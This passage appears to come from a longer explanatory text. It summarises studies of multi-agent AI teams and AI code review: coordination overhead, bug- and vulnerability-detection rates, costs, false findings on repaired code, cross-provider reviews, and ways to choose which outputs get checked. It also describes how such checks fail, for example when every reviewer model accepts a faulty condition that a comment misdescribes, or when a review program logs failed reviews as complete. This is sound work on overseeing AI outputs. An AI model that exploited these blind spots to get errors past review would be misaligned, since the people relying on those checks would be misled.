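*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks that involve browsing, editing files or planning, which short-answer questions don't test. Agents in an independent team work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralized team has a lead agent that directs the others and checks their work. Members of a decentralized team discuss the task as equals. A hybrid team combines a lead agent with discussion among the members.

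Coordination overhead, measured as the extra turns a team took compared with a single agent, was 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralized teams, 285% for centralized teams and 515% for hybrid teams. A hybrid team took about six times as many turns as one agent. The study set the same maximum number of steps for teams and single agents, so single agents must often have stopped well before the limit, unless steps and turns mean different things.

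The benefit depended on the task far more than on the overhead. The table shows how the best and worst kinds of team changed the success rate, relative to a single agent:

| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | −2% | −15% |
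| Planning in a game | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, agents could examine filings, news and figures at the same time. In the planning game, each step depended on the last, and a team sent messages about a recipe that one agent could have looked up. Both software sets used only 20 tasks per configuration, so the smaller differences in their results may be noise.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the agents' records, how much extra work coordination failures caused. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, so if a single agent fails on 40% of tasks, a team would fail on about 44% to 52%. The larger figures are some evidence that a lead agent that checks the work reduces wasted effort, but they don't measure how far a false belief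 spreads.

### What a code review costs

Software projects record their bugs, which makes it easier to compare the resources a review uses with its results. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built CRBugBench from 1,000 real code changes in 98 public projects. Each change had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the project accepted the change, and the other half were found afterwards.

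The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, included the known bug in its top five findings in 71.9% of cases. A review cost $2.97 and took 9.8 minutes on average. Because every change in the benchmark contains a known bug, that works out to about $4.10 per known bug found. If only one change in ten contained a bug, each one found would cost about $41. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 78% as many bugs for 21% of the price.

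The price doesn't include the time it takes to read the findings. Opus 5 wrote about six findings and more than a thousand words per change. Only the known bug is confirmed, so the benchmark doesn't show how many of the other findings were false alarms.

Yang and colleagues also tried several ways of putting more resources into a review. The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged over the two groups of bugs. Only the fifth row includes other models (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8).

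| Kind of review | Known bugs in top five findings (%) | Cost ($) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.3 | 1.77 | 4.5 |
| One agent, told to be comprehensive | 62.7 | 1.59 | 6.9 |
| A second agent improves the first review | 59.6 | 3.62 | 10.8 |
| Three reviews by one model, merged | 60.8 | 6.31 | 16.8 |
| Three reviews by three models, merged | 59.8 | 6.24 | 19.1 |
| Five reviews by one model, merged | 62.0 | 9.77 | 25.2 |

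Mixing models had no visible advantage over asking one model three times, although the three models found similar shares of the bugs on their own. Changing the prompt did as well as merging five reviews, at about a sixth of the price. The changed prompt also produced longer lists of findings, so part of its gain came from giving the reader more to read. Waiting time rose almost in proportion to the number of reviews, as it would if they ran one after another. Running them in parallel should take much less time for the same number of tokens.

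Adding reviewers also doesn't help when they all rely on the same statement. In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, a condition in the code was wrong, but a comment beside it and the description of the change both described the intended behaviour. Every model endorsed the faulty condition. The review agents executed code in only about 8% of their turns, so they had little chance to detect that the code didn't behave as described.

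### Objections to repaired code

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, ran eight models on 265 code changes that had introduced security flaws into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. They then ran the same models on versions in which the flaw had been repaired. Six of the eight are shown here:

| Model | Flaws found (%) | Repaired changes with any finding (%) | Estimated cost ($) | Minutes |
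|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1 | 92.5 | 3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2 | 82.6 | 0.60 | 3.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7 | 97.4 | 4.99 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | 85.3 | 0.44 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8 | 59.6 | 0.74 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5 | 75.8 | 3.33 | 11.5 |

Yang and colleagues stress that the findings on repaired code are not a false-alarm rate. A repaired change may contain other, unrecorded flaws, and the study didn't check whether the remaining findings were right. The figures do give an upper limit on that rate. If a project let any finding block a change, these reviewers would have stopped between 60% and 97% of the repaired ones.

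They also show that the mere existence of an objection is weak evidence of a flaw, so someone has to read the objection and test it. Opus 5.5 reported something on 98% of the flawed changes and 85% of the repaired ones, so the presence of a finding raises the odds of the recorded flaw by only about 15%.

Price was a poor guide to quality. The four best models were statistically tied, although the most expensive cost eleven times as much per scan as the cheapest. Spending more on one model sometimes helped. Opus 5.5 found 81.5% of the flaws when run inside a security program from Anthropic, compared with 73.8% on the same tasks without the program. But the typical cost was ten times as high with the program, which produced 8.4 findings per change, compared with 2.5 from the plain review.

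Models added after the first three found few more flaws and cost more per flaw. Grok, GPT-6 Sol and GLM together found 238 of the 265 flaws, for about $10 each. Adding Opus 5.5 to all 265 reviews would have cost about $39 for each of the three further flaws it found. The remaining four models found one more, for about $1,300. All eight models missed 23 flaws, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of those flaws may be hard to find, or the judge may have been too strict.

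### Twenty reviews by another provider

In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex review each other's answers to 20 questions about a codebase. Eight of the 20 reviews (40%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 64%) found something that would substantially improve the answer. One Claude model judged whether the findings met that standard, and an agent had written the questions, so the rate may be quite different in ordinary use.

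The delay depended heavily on which model reviewed which. Codex typically took 25 seconds to review an answer that had taken Claude 283 seconds, while Claude took 118 seconds to review an answer that had taken Codex 78. Waiting for the review would therefore add about 9% to the time when Codex reviews Claude and 150% when Claude reviews Codex. In the pilot, the review arrived after the answer had gone out, so nobody waited. Doing the same in a team saves time, but the next agent may already be building on the error by the time the reviewer objects.

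Xu and Chen also found that their program had counted some failed reviews as complete. A reviewer that had received 1% of the text could report no problems, and the program would record that it had found nothing. Such failures make reviews look unnecessary and would mislead a developer who uses past results to decide which reviews to skip.

### Choosing what to check

If most reviews find nothing, a team could save money by checking only some results. The inequality from the worked example suggests checking those where *p*, the chance of an error, or *L* is high. Disagreement between models is a sign that *p* is high. *L* is high for a claim that feeds many others, because one error would spoil them all. It is also high for an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting the raw data or sending a report to a client, because discovering the error later no longer helps.

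Checking only where models disagree can be efficient. In Ning Liu's coding test, described earlier, the tasks on which the four models' programs differed made up about a tenth of the work, and checking only those could have caught 8 of the vote's 15 errors.

This method misses the remaining 7 errors. When all the models make the same mistake, no disagreement triggers a check, so the errors that make up the shared-error floor go unchecked. The method also misses false inputs that all the agents share, such as the report that the duplicates are gone, but the other two triggers would still apply there. The sample size, the standard errors and every table depend on that report, so someone should count the records before the analysis starts, however firmly the agents agree. The team should also count them before it deletes the raw file, which is the only evidence that could expose the mistake.

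A team can estimate how many errors it is missing by checking a few undisputed results at random. If 5% of undisputed results are wrong, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one error. Each check has to go back to the source.

Xu and Chen are testing a way to select reviews that uses less compute. A small model is given only facts such as the type of task, the length of the answer and whether an error occurred, and predicts whether a review is worth having. The reviewer still runs every time, so they can count the important reviews that would have been skipped. The small model has to do better than random skipping. If 8 of 20 reviews contain something important, skipping 10 at random loses 4 of those 8 on average. By 7 October 2026, Xu and Chen had collected eight usable cases and had not reported a result for the method.
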